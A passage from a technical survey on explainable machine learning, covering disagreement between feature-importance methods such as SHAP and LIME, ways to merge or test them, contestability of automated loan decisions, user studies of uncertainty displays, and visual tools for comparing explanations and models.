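A more direct test is to change a feature and see whether the model's decision changes. *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to LIME and SHAP, using models that predicted from geological data whether drilling would find oil or gas.

Each feature receives two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of changes to the feature that switch the model's decision while every other feature stays the same. Sufficiency is the share of cases with the opposite decision that switch when the feature's original value is copied into them.

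Suppose the bank lends to anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.4. The loan applicant's is 0.7, so she gets her loan. Without her good payment history it would be 0.3, so that feature has a necessity of 1. With a large loan it would still be 0.5, so the small loan has a necessity of 0. The four background people are all below 0.4. A good payment history would raise only C, who has savings, above the threshold, so its sufficiency is 1/4. A small loan would not raise any of them to 0.4, so its sufficiency is 0. SHAP's scores would not show these differences, because each feature scored 0.2 when the applicant was compared with a person who has none of the three advantages.

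Chowdhury and colleagues reasoned that in a robust ranking, necessity and sufficiency should both be highest for the first feature and fall with each rank. They tested this on 101 cases. With logistic regression and a random forest, SHAP's rankings passed the necessity test. With a naive Bayes model and a combined model, the second-ranked features were more necessary than the first-ranked ones, for both SHAP and LIME. The combined model adds little independent confirmation, because naive Bayes has five sevenths of the weight in it. SHAP's rankings did well on sufficiency for all four models.

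The random forest results reveal a weakness in the necessity test, since two explainers can evidently pass it while often ranking different features first. LIME's rankings passed most clearly for this model, and SHAP's passed too. Yet with all features included, LIME most often ranked an index of seismic signs of oil and gas first (48 of 101 cases), while SHAP most often ranked a calibrated estimate of the chance of success first (55 cases). One reason both can pass may be that the test, as the paper's diagram describes it, uses each feature's average necessity over the dataset, and a feature that matters little on average can still decide a particular case.

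Changing one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. At the bank that requires either a good payment history or savings, each feature would have a necessity of 0 for an applicant with both. A failed test may therefore mean only that SHAP or LIME measures something different from the test. The drilling data are proprietary, so other researchers cannot repeat the analysis.

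### Merging explanations

Instead of choosing an explainer, an analyst can combine several. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, convert each explainer's scores to ranks, so that differences of scale no longer matter, and average the ranks. Explainers that agree more with the others get more weight. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank that explainer $i$ gives feature $j$ and $c_i$ is the explainer's average agreement with the others, the combined rank is essentially

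$$\bar r_j=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,r_{ij}}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

One way to measure agreement between two explainers is to count the top-k features they share. Pirie and colleagues prefer a measure that uses other cases from the data. For a given case, it finds the cases with the most similar feature rankings under the first explainer, then checks whether their rankings are also similar to the given case's under the second. This uses more information than comparing two short lists, but it measures whether the explainers find the same cases similar, not whether they rank the same features highly. If the second explainer reversed every ranking of the first, both would still find the same cases similar, and the measure would count them as well aligned. Averaging the two explainers' ranks would then leave all features tied.

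Weighting by agreement also favours whichever assumption the most explainers share. With the applicant herself as a fifth background row, marginal filling-in ranked her small loan last, and conditional filling-in ranked it first. If an analyst combines two explainers that use marginal filling-in with one that uses conditional filling-in, and measures agreement by the top two features, the small loan comes last. With one marginal and two conditional explainers, it comes first, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Payment history and savings have equal scores in this example, and AGREE breaks ties at random, so their order can also change from run to run.

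To evaluate their method, Pirie and colleagues use the combined ranks as feature weights in a separate nearest-neighbour classifier and observe how its performance changes. They report that, for local explanations, their measure captures disagreement more precisely than simple overlap does. Like AXE, this test favours rankings that are useful for prediction, whether or not the original model uses the same features.

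### Changing the model until explainers agree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model rather than the explainers, making agreement between explainers a training goal alongside accurate prediction. According to the paper, consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but it makes the choice of explainer matter less and can serve as a sanity check.

In the loan data where payment history ($P$) and savings ($S$) always match, the models $0.1+0.4PS+0.2L$ and $0.1+0.4P+0.2L$ make the same predictions for everyone. Explainers disagree about the first model because two features interact. For the second, SHAP, LIME and replacing one feature at a time all give 0.4 for $P$, 0 for $S$ and 0.2 for $L$. Training for consensus would favour the second model without reducing accuracy on these data, and the agreed scores would describe that model correctly, though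 not necessarily the borrowers. If the data included people with only one of the two advantages, and the interaction were real, the second model would predict less well than the first.

Splitting the data can make explainers agree without retraining the model. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how explainers handle interactions and correlated features, and divides the data into regions where these two causes have as little influence as possible. Among loan applicants with savings, for example, the model reduces to $0.1+0.4P+0.2L$, and all three explainers give a good payment history 0.4. Among those without savings, they all give it 0. The difference between the two regions shows the interaction that caused the conflict, which an average would have hidden. With many interacting features, however, an analyst may need many regions.

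### When agreement is evidence of faithfulness

When two explainers estimate the same quantity, agreement between them mainly shows that the scores were calculated correctly. KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP, for example, should give the same scores if they use the same background data and enough samples. If their scores differ under those conditions, at least one calculation is inaccurate. Matching scores don't show that the background data is a suitable baseline, because both methods use the same data.

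Explainers with different formulas can agree because they share an assumption. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both gave the loan applicant's payment history 0.2, because both divide up the gap between her prediction and the comparison person's. Their agreement does not mean that losing her good history would change her prediction by only 0.2. LIME and SHAP also both query the model with artificial inputs, so an attack like the one by Slack and colleagues can make both attribute the prediction to the same harmless feature.

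Methods can also fail together without any deception. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2019 benchmark, ROAR, in which many popular methods estimated importance no better than random. ROAR removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Averaging in more methods of this quality would not make the combined explanation faithful.

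Agreement between explainers is more informative when they would give different scores for a more complicated model. SHAP, LIME and replacing one feature at a time agreed on the small loan, which acts independently, but not on payment history, which interacts with savings. Their agreement on a feature therefore suggests that it acts independently, though they can also agree when opposite interactions cancel out. An analyst can check by changing the feature under several combinations of the other features' values and running the model on each.

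### One ranking as the reason for a decision

Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant only the top feature from one explainer. She may spend a year improving that feature, or base a complaint on it, when another explainer would have ranked a different feature first. A lender with several explainers could also pick the reason she is least able to object to.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should make a decision maker reverse a decision by its own standards. They call a bank's rejection of a loan applicant normatively contestable if she would in fact have repaid, and epistemically contestable if the true repayment probability for someone with her features is above the bank's threshold. An error in the model's treatment of other, similar people establishes neither condition, so it doesn't show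 that the rejection was wrong.

They prove that a conflict between an explanation and a correct intuition usually reveals only an error of this weaker kind. Suppose that a higher income never lowers the chance of repayment, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient. If LIME's perturbations stay close to the applicant and vary each feature independently, the model must be wrong somewhere nearby, provided that

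$$\mathbb E\bigl[(g(z)-f(z))^2\bigr]<\operatorname{Var}(w_k z_k).$$

The left side is the average squared error of LIME's linear model $g$ over the perturbations $z$. The right side is the variance of income's term in that model, which is its coefficient $w_k$ times its value $z_k$. Without this condition, the negative sign could come from a poor linear fit.

Even then, the decision can be right. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a repayment probability of 0.30 at her actual income and 0.25 at a slightly higher one. At least one figure is wrong, but if the true probability is 0.30 at both incomes, a bank that requires at least 0.4 is correct to reject her.

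The proofs of Freiesleben and colleagues do not cover disagreement between explainers, but such disagreement would be even weaker grounds for reversal, because it can occur without any error. The bank's model could have predicted every borrower's repayment probability perfectly even though the loan applicant's payment history scored 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the explainer.

They identify three kinds of evidence that do count. One is disagreement between equally good models' predictions. In the data where payment history and savings always match, three models fit equally well. For a new applicant who has savings, no good payment history and a large loan, two of them predict 0.1 and the third predicts 0.5. With an approval threshold of 0.4, the first two reject her and the third approves her. One model is wrong about her if rejection is correct, and two are wrong if approval is correct,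 so a model picked at random has at least a one in three chance of being wrong. This gives her a serious reason to ask for a review, although it doesn't prove that she should get the loan. The original applicant has no such argument, since all three models give her 0.7, however much their scores for payment history differ.

People can also contest a decision because the data were wrong. If a clerk overlooked the original applicant's savings, the model's output falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the bank rejects her. To prove the mistake matters, she needs to see her recorded data and find out what the model predicts with the correct entry. The last ground for contesting a decision is evidence that the model did not receive. For example, a student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay.

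Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the European Union may already have a right to such evidence under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets them contest certain fully automated decisions, though they note that the regulation barely spells out the right to contest. Providing the evidence would also be expensive, since a bank would have to train several models that each meet its standards and answer applicants' queries. It might also have to reveal trade secrets. They reply that if a decision maker cannot support a proper challenge, it may be questionable to automate the decision at all.

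## Experiments on people shown uncertain scores

An interval around a feature-importance score is useful only if people read it correctly and make better decisions with it. Experiments can measure four outcomes. Trust is how much people say they believe the system. Comprehension is whether they can tell what a chart shows and what it leaves out. Decision accuracy is the share of their decisions that are right. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only if some predictions are wrong.

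A display can improve one outcome and harm another. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, participants classified images and texts with advice from an AI. Inductive explanations, which generalise from examples, led them to rely too much on the advice.

### Two ways to handle a doubtful measurement

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested ways to show how errors in the input make the scores uncertain. They calculated each score by multiplying a feature's LIME coefficient by its value, so an error in the value carries over to the score. Suppose the coefficient for alcohol in a wine is two quality points per percentage point. If the alcohol reading may be off by one percentage point either way, the score for alcohol may be off by two quality points. Their first method shows this margin beside the score.

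As written, the formula keeps the coefficients fixed, so only the badly measured feature gets a margin. In the loan example, a clerk's mistake about savings also distorted the SHAP score for payment history. A margin beside only the savings score would not have revealed this.

Their second method suppresses uncertain features. It adds a penalty to LIME's objective:

$$\min_w\;\sum_x c(x)\bigl(f(x)-w^{\top}x\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i^2w_i^2.$$

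Here $c(x)$ is the weight of a perturbation, $w_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its measurement error. A feature with no error has no penalty. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the coefficients of uncertain features closer to zero, and the other coefficients change to keep the fit close. In one of the paper's examples, the score for alcohol fell from 2.5 to 1.3 and the score for vinegar taint went from −1.2 to −0.5. The score for sulphates rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and the score for sulphur dioxide rose from 0.9 to 1.4.

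When features overlap, suppression can hide an important one completely. Suppose the bank uses the first loan model, $0.1+0.4PS+0.2L$, and LIME draws its perturbations from data in which payment history and savings always match. With an intercept, the linear model fits exactly whenever the coefficients of these two features sum to 0.4. If only the savings entry is in doubt, even a tiny penalty gives savings 0 and payment history the full 0.4. But the model's output would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 if the applicant turned out to have no savings. An applicant who saw the zero would have no reason to check her savings entry.

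Wang and colleagues warn that suppressed scores may lead some users to think that a feature hardly affects the model. They recommend using the unsuppressed scores as the main explanation and the suppressed ones as a supplement. They also tried adding the penalty while training the model, which makes the model depend less on uncertain features, so that low scores for those features are accurate. But this requires access to the training process.

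Their evidence that suppression makes explanations more faithful is weaker than it looks. They compare the explanation's output for a noisy reading $x+\varepsilon$ with the model's output for the correct reading $x$. If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared difference is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f(x)-w^{\top}(x+\varepsilon))^2\bigr]=\bigl(f(x)-w^{\top}x\bigr)^2+\sum_i\sigma_i^2w_i^2.$$

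The last term is the same penalty that the method minimises, so minimising it improves the score. An explanation that is unaffected by the noise also scores better, even if the noise changes the model's output. Such an explanation may suit someone who wants to know about the wine, but it does not help someone checking what the model does with the readings it received.

### Wine inspectors with uncertain scores

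In the main experiment, online participants played quality inspectors at a winery. They saw five chemical readings for each wine and a predicted quality score from 0 to 100, and had to accept wines above 50 and reject the rest. Two readings, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain. Every version of the display showed the errors in the readings and the uncertainty of the prediction, so the experiment tested what people gain from also seeing uncertainty in the feature-importance scores.

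Wang and colleagues analysed data from 131 participants, who each used two of five versions, with 15 wines per version. One version had no feature-importance scores, and the table compares the other four. The margins were plus-or-minus numbers covering 90% of the likely values. Trust, confidence and helpfulness are ratings on a seven-point scale, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". A dash means no significant difference from ordinary scores.

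| Outcome | Ordinary scores | With margins | Suppressed | Suppressed, with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | – | – |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 (–) | 13.9 | 13.6 (–) |
| Trust | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence | 1.22 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | – | 2.26 | 2.30 |

Margins on ordinary scores made participants about 20% slower and had no significant effect on the other outcomes in the table. Suppression raised trust and helpfulness, and when no margins were shown, it also raised confidence and the number of correct decisions. Wang and colleagues call the effects on confidence and decisions less significant than those on trust and helpfulness.

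The gain in correct decisions does not show better judgement, because every prediction in the experiment was on the right side of 50. A participant who copied the system would have got all 15 wines right. Participants wrongly overruled the system about 2.4 times in 15 with ordinary scores and about 1.1 times with suppressed scores. If the system were right 80% of the time and participants overruled its wrong predictions at these same rates, suppression would raise decision accuracy from about 70% to 76%, but the share of the system's errors that participants caught would fall from 16% to 7%. Wang and colleagues expect suppressed explanations to cause inappropriate trust in wrong predictions, but left that test to later work.

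Suppression also changed the total quality score on the screen and narrowed its uncertainty. In interviews before the experiment, three people saw totals further above 50 after suppression and raised their own estimates. The higher trust may therefore come from a more decisive-looking prediction and have little to do with how the display divided credit among the features.

Wang and colleagues recommend moderate suppression, but their experiment did not compare different strengths. They based this advice partly on interviews with 12 people from a university. Most interviewees accepted strong suppression, but one wanted the scores reduced by half at most, because she could not tell whether the suppressed scores were accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the strength.

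The interviews also show how people can misread margins. One man became less certain of his estimate because the scores, as well as the prediction, were uncertain. He counted the same uncertainty twice, since the margins on the scores only break down the margin on the total. Another interviewee expected the scores' margins to add up to the total's margin, but independent errors combine through their squares, so margins of 3 and 4 give a total margin of 5.

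One woman used a margin to support what she already believed. She had learned from the background sheet that low vinegar taint improves a wine, but the system gave a wine with low taint a score of −0.1 for this feature, with a margin of 1.0. She added the full 1.0 to her estimate and felt this made it more accurate, although the margin also allowed an equally large change in the other direction. Practitioners and clinicians in other studies preferred explanations that matched their expectations, and a wide interval makes such a match easier to find.

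Reactions also depended on personality. When ordinary scores were shown with margins, people who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave estimates that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for less tolerant people. This analysis was exploratory and relied on three general questions about tolerance. If the difference is real, an average over all users can hide opposite reactions to the same display.

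### Confidence as a percentage or a frequency

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, tested two ways of expressing how certain a prediction is. They did not test ways of expressing uncertainty about the reasons for a prediction, so the study is only indirect evidence about showing intervals for feature-importance scores.

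The 86 participants imagined living in a retirement village that used an AI to predict heart disease. They guessed the outcome for each of four residents, then read the AI's prediction with a short explanation in words. One explanation mentioned a resident's good blood pressure, then gave her age and high triglycerides as the reasons for predicting a heart problem. Participants rated how likely they were to accept the prediction, then read a statement of its uncertainty and rated their likelihood of accepting it again.

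One group of 29 read only that the AI was, for example, 90% confident. A second group of 28 also read a frequency: out of 200 residents like this one, the AI had correctly predicted that 180 were at risk. A third group of 29 saw the percentage first and the frequency version second. Zukerman and Maruf made up the figures, using 90% or 65% confidence and 200 or 20 similar residents.

The size of the percentage mattered more than its format. In the first two groups together, 90% confidence raised acceptance by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, and 65% lowered it by 0.25. The format made no significant difference between these two groups. In the third group, 90% raised acceptance by 0.53 and 65% lowered it by 0.51. Acceptance fell at 65% even though that is well above chance, so participants had apparently assumed a higher figure when they were shown none.

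People liked the frequency version much better when they could compare the two. In the third group, which saw both, participants chose it as more helpful for making a decision in 90 of 116 answers and chose the percentage alone in 10. When each group saw only one format, participants said it helped in 100 of 112 answers in the frequency group and 92 of 116 in the percentage group, which is not a significant difference. The frequency version also included the percentage and always came second, so its extra information or its position may explain the preference.

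In the second group, acceptance rose by 0.43 when the frequency referred to 200 residents and fell by 0.23 when it referred to 20. This suggests that people give less weight to a small sample. However, the large sample appeared only with confident predictions of disease and unconfident predictions of health, and the small sample only with unconfident predictions of disease and confident predictions of health. The difference could instead arise because people treat confidence differently for good and bad news.

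Information about uncertainty also weakened the influence of participants' own guesses. In the third group, acceptance fell by 0.27 for predictions they had agreed with and rose by 0.32 for those they had disagreed with. This could be a useful correction. However, the study measured acceptance and opinions about explanations, and it could not show whether people accepted the right predictions because their decisions had no right or wrong answer.

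If people assume that a score without an interval is precise, a wide interval could make them less likely to accept the prediction. That would often be a mistake, because the scores can be uncertain even when the prediction is not. An experiment on intervals would need to test whether people can distinguish uncertainty in the scores from uncertainty in the prediction.

### What people infer from bars without intervals

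People draw conclusions from importance scores that the scores don't support, even when the scores are shown without intervals. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four types of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease: a bar chart of global importance scores, a map of how the prediction changed with two features, a statement of what changes would have led to a low-risk prediction, and the model itself. The models were simple (a logistic regression and a decision tree), so all the explanations were faithful.

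For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, for example that glucose was the most important factor. The other was about something it left out. For the bar chart, one such statement was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because global bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

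With the bar chart, 68% of participants correctly judged what it showed, but far fewer recognised what it left out. On this second question, the statement about changes had the highest share of correct answers, at 39%, and the bar chart's share was significantly lower. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" in fewer than two of eight answers, although it was correct in four. Those who misjudged what the bar chart left out were more confident than those who judged it correctly.

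Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to overinterpret. With the bar chart and the map, participants did best on questions about what the explanation showed and worst on questions about what it left out. The study compared four types of explanation and asked different questions about each, so the questions may account for some of this pattern. Participants may also have answered from general knowledge instead of the chart, since many people know that a high body mass index is associated with diabetes.

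Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, found a similar problem with local scores. In two experiments with 546 participants in total, they compared three charts of SHAP scores for predicted house prices. A bar chart starts every bar at zero. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended, so the bars lead from the base value to the prediction. A force plot lines up the positive and negative scores on either side of the prediction, like opposing forces.

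Each participant used two of the charts, with nine questions for each. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether their effects were positive or negative, and what several features contributed together. The regression for the first experiment, with 267 participants, implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
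|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Positive or negative effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effect | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The bar chart and the waterfall plot did not differ significantly overall or on combined effects, which waterfall plots are supposed to make clear. Participants did worse with the force plot and rated it less informative. In the second experiment, with 279 new participants, Collaris and colleagues reversed the waterfall's reading direction and moved the force plot's positive scores to the right. Neither change helped much. In the combined data, people with more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

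The low figures for positive and negative effects come partly from questions about what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP scores don't show this, yet 91% of participants expected a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many used common sense about houses. In the loan example, two banks' models gave payment history the same SHAP score, but losing that history affected their predictions differently. A narrow interval around that score would be correct at both banks and might make people even more confident in the wrong answer.

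None of the three charts shows uncertainty, which Collaris and colleagues leave to future research. Their results suggest starting with the bar chart, since people understood it about as well as the waterfall plot and it avoids an ambiguity about error bars. In a waterfall plot, the end of a bar depends on all the bars before it, so a reader could take an error bar there as the uncertainty of one score or of the running total.

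### Comparing formats for uncertain scores

The loan example shows what different formats would reveal or hide. When SHAP draws two of the four background rows, payment history and savings can each score 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The two scores always add up to 0.4, so one is high when the other is low.

Separate error bars would give both features a score of 0.2 with a range from 0.1 to 0.3. Each range is correct, but the bars do not show how the two scores are connected. Some of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed used margins to imagine the worst case. An applicant who did this with both bars would assume a score of 0.1 for each feature, a combination that no sample produces. The bars also do not show how often one feature ranks above the other.

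Shaded intervals can show which values within the range are more likely. Wang and colleagues first tried violin plots, shapes that are widest at the most likely values, but many online participants had trouble learning to read them, so the researchers switched to plus-or-minus numbers in a table. In other pilot studies, where participants had passed a graph-reading test, violin plots raised trust in the system compared with plain bars. These results don't show that participants understood the scores better or made better decisions.

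Another option is to plot one dot per run for each feature and join the dots from the same run with a line. For the loan applicant, the lines would cross, showing that a high score for savings comes with a low one for payment history. General research offers some support for showing individual outcomes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Hullman, Resnick and Adar, in which animated random draws helped people judge the reliability of an ordering of variables better than error bars and violin plots did. They also cite work by Kay and colleagues in which dots that each stood for an equal share of the probability helped people judge probabilities and make decisions. Neither group tested feature-importance scores. Dots from repeated runs also show only what varies between the runs. If every run used the same unsuitable background rows, the dots would still cluster tightly and make the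 scores look reliable.

Words take up little space, but readers may interpret them differently. Zukerman and Maruf describe an earlier study in which patients judged a risk for "people like you" to be higher and less accurate than a general risk when they read it only in words, but not when numbers were added. For the loan applicant, it would be more precise to say that savings ranked above payment history in two of the six possible samples, below it in two and level with it in two than to call the ranking "uncertain". The results on heart disease predictions suggest that people would like frequencies such as these, but not that they would make better decisions with them.

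A chart can also omit a ranking that the evidence doesn't support, as the partial orders of Laberge and colleagues do. Unlike suppression, this keeps the sizes of the scores. However, a list has to put some feature at the top, and readers may assume it is the most important. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues seldom recognised missing information on their own, so a chart would probably need to group payment history and savings and label them as having no reliable order.

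None of these four studies tested withholding a ranking, or showed people how much scores vary from random sampling or from retraining the model. An experiment could show people the same SHAP scores as plain bars, with error bars, as joined dots or in groups without a ranking, and ask which features would keep their order in another run. If it included wrong predictions, it could also measure how often each format helps people catch them.

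## Interfaces for comparing several explanations

Error bars and joined dots show how much one explainer's scores vary. Comparing SHAP with LIME, or one model with another, requires several explanations on the same screen, and researchers have built systems for this. Whether a system compares explainers or models matters because the scores differ for different reasons. SHAP and LIME give the loan applicant's payment history 0.2 and 0.3 because they calculate different things about one model, whereas the scores of 0.4 and 0 come from two different models, $0.1+0.4P+0.2L$ and $0.1+0.4S+0.2L$. Two bar charts side by side would look much the same in either case.

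### Several explainers for one model

Data scientists who run two explainers on thousands of applicants can't compare the charts one by one. Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues (2024), in *MOUNTAINEER*, describe a tool that finds the groups of applicants on whom explainers disagree. It runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a document in which data scientists write and run code, and it condenses each explainer's scores into a graph, meaning dots joined by lines. An algorithm called Mapper builds the graph in four steps:

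1. Treat each applicant's list of scores as a point, so that applicants with similar explanations lie close together.
2. Divide the range of the model's predicted probabilities into overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, group the applicants whose points are close. Each group becomes a dot.
4. Join two dots if they have applicants in common, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

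The graph is a single line if the scores change gradually as the predicted probability rises. The line splits where applicants with similar predictions fall into two groups with different explanations, and the branches form a loop if they meet again.

The tool compares two graphs by their bottleneck distance. It records the predicted probabilities at which each branch or loop begins and ends, matches the branches and loops of the two graphs as closely as possible, and takes the largest remaining mismatch as the distance. An unmatched loop counts as a mismatch of half its length. For example, if one graph has a loop from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other is identical but lacks the loop, the distance is 0.2.

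The screen has five linked views. The user starts with a heatmap of the distances between all pairs of explainers and clicks on a pair to see its two graphs side by side. Selecting dots in one graph recolours the other to show where the same applicants are. A third view shows how the selected applicants' feature values differ from everyone else's, and a fourth compares the two explainers' average scores, rescaled so that each explainer's largest is 5. The last view is a flat map of the data, where the user can also select applicants by drawing around them or typing a query.

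Solunke and colleagues tried the tool on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, using seven explainers and a neural network that Han and colleagues had used. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and replacing one feature at a time produced similar line-shaped graphs and had the same four leading features. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad produced graphs with loops, and three of their four leading features were different. The plain gradients' loop separated applicants with recent credit enquiries, for whom the time since the last enquiry had a high score, from applicants with older enquiries, for whom it had a low score. SmoothGrad's three loops divided applicants in the same way.

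Solunke and colleagues conclude that the larger group of methods cannot detect a feature that matters only at low values. This is true of gradient times input when the low values are close to zero, because the product is then small however steep the slope. But Han and colleagues had already proved that the two groups estimate different things. The tool usefully showed which applicants and which feature accounted for the split.

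A small bottleneck distance does not prove that two explainers agree, because it compares only the shapes of their graphs. Suppose two explainers produce the same scores, except that one swaps the scores for payment history and savings. Their graphs would be identical and the distance zero, although the explainers disagree about which feature matters. The user would see this disagreement only in the view of average scores. The shape of a graph also depends on Mapper's settings. The tool resamples the data and chooses the number of intervals that gives the most stable graph, but this search is the slowest step and can make the tool impractical for large datasets.

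*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows rules beside feature-importance scores, whereas earlier comparison tools such as Visagreement (2025) cover only scores. The rules come from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each path from the top of a tree to a prediction is a rule, for example "if savings are low and the loan is long, predict a bad credit risk". The program collects these paths, merges repeated conditions on the same feature and counts how many rules for each class mention each range of values.

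XALIGN shows grids for Tree SHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, each with one row per feature and one column per range of values. A red cell means that values in this range raise the prediction for the chosen class on average, and a blue cell means that they lower it. The square on each cell grows with the number of rules. The user picks a class, some features and the number of ranges, looks for cells where colours and squares conflict, and judges those cells using their knowledge of the subject. They can then change the data, the rules or the explainer and start again, though the case studies stop before this step.

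In one case study on the German credit data, a forest of 200 trees classified 75.67% of 300 test applicants correctly. All three explainers and the rules linked savings below 100 marks to bad credit. The explainers also agreed on the feature for other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution with that feature.

Such a conflict is hard to interpret, because the number of rules that contain a feature does not measure its effect on the prediction. The feature at the top of a tree appears in every rule from that tree, even if it hardly changes the prediction, and a condition deep in a tree can add rules that apply to almost no cases. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that in a second case study, on weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event appeared in many rules for all three classes while its cells stayed pale.

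The disagreement about age is more suspicious because Tree SHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. Tree SHAP and LIME gave the youngest applicants positive scores and several older groups negative ones, while KernelSHAP was close to neutral for everyone but the youngest. An analyst who saw this pattern should check the settings and the sample size before concluding that the effect of age is uncertain.

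Averaging within cells can also hide interactions. With $(0,0,0)$ as the comparison person, the first loan model gives a good payment history a SHAP score of 0.2 for people with savings and 0 for people without. If the two groups are equally large, the cell shows the average, 0.1, even though no one in either group has that score.

### Several models of one task

Other systems show a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well. The differences users see are between these models and don't show how uncertain the importance scores are for the bank's deployed model.

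TimberTrek (2022) displays a set of decision trees as a sunburst chart, a circle of nested rings. According to Iin (2025), in *VAR*, it helps users see which features and decision paths the trees share. If the bank's two rival formulas were written as trees, one would test payment history and loan size, and the other would test savings and loan size. A developer could see from the chart that equally good trees start from different facts about the borrower.

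Iin's own system, VAR, leaves out the structure of the trees and compares them by their results. Each tree is a dot in a scatter plot, and the user chooses what the two axes and the colour stand for, such as accuracy, training loss or the number of leaves, the end points of a tree. A heatmap mode also colours the space between the dots by interpolation. The usual form of this calculation is

$$\text{colour}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\varphi(\lVert x-c_j\rVert),\qquad \varphi(r)=\frac{r\log(1+\sqrt r)}{1+r^{0.1}},$$

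where $c_j$ is the position of tree $j$ and the weights $w_j$ make the surface match the known value at every dot. The colour between dots is therefore an estimate and need not correspond to any tree that exists. In case studies on credit and criminal-justice data, the plots showed small trees that predicted new cases about as well as larger ones.

These case studies compare performance, and their plots don't include feature-importance scores. Iin mentions an earlier design that would plot each model as a dot, with one axis for each feature's importance. For the three loan models that fit the data in which payment history and savings always match, the dots would lie at (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). They would form a downward-sloping line, showing that as one feature's importance rises, the other's falls by the same amount.

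Automated machine learning packages train many models and usually recommend the best one, so users may never learn that other models did almost as well. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) presents ARSA ML, a dashboard for two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O. The user chooses a performance measure and sets a tolerance for how far a model may fall short of the best one, guided by a plot of how many models would qualify at each tolerance. The dashboard then lists the qualifying models and shows how much their predictions differ for each person. A table compares the best model's top three features with the features that most often rank first, second and third in the other models, and a heatmap shows each model's top features in a separate row.

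In the example on jobs data, the best model was a combination of other models. H2O does not supply feature importance for such combinations, so the model's column in the table was empty. Users would have seen which features the other models relied on, with "city" most often ranked first, but no feature importance for the model they were most likely to use.

Woźnica and colleagues also measure how freely somebody could choose a model for its explanation, a practice known as x-hacking. Their measure is

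$$\text{XHack}=1-\max_i\,(\text{share of qualifying models with feature } i \text{ in their top } k).$$

When the measure is 0.6, the most widely shared feature is in the top $k$ of only 40% of the models. The paper claims that when the measure is 0, nobody can manipulate the explanation without giving up performance, but the two rival loan formulas are a counterexample. With $k=2$, the small loan is in the top two for both formulas, so the measure is 0. The bank could still choose one formula to present payment history as the main factor, or the other to present savings. With $k=1$, the measure is 0.5.

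On 28 datasets, AutoGluon's models mostly had values near zero at small tolerances, and H2O's were clearly higher. Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this comparison. They limited H2O to 20 models because of memory errors, and they had to calculate importance differently for some models, so part of the gap may come from that difference in method.

MOUNTAINEER can also compare models. Solunke and colleagues trained six models to predict whether adults in New York State had a job, with accuracies from 71.9% to 77.0%. They explained five with LIME and used the coefficients of the sixth, a logistic regression, so its differences from the others could come from the model, the explainer or both. On average, three models relied only on age and schooling, while the rest also used features such as cognitive difficulty. The researchers then found that all six models wrongly predicted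 that most employed people with a cognitive difficulty had no job (between 74% and about 95% of them). The graphs prompted this search, but a table of error rates by group would have shown the same problem.

### Explanations that fill each other's gaps

An earlier experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues had shown that people read things into a clear explanation that it does not contain. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, respond with a framework for pairing explanations. A designer lists what the main explanation leaves out and what users are likely to misread, then looks for a second explanation that meets four criteria:

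- Novelty: it contains information that the main explanation lacks.
- Granularity: it can give a broader or more detailed view, such as the scores for one house beside a ranking for all houses.
- Non-redundancy: it repeats little of the main explanation.
- Coherency: it has enough in common with the main explanation for readers to connect the two.

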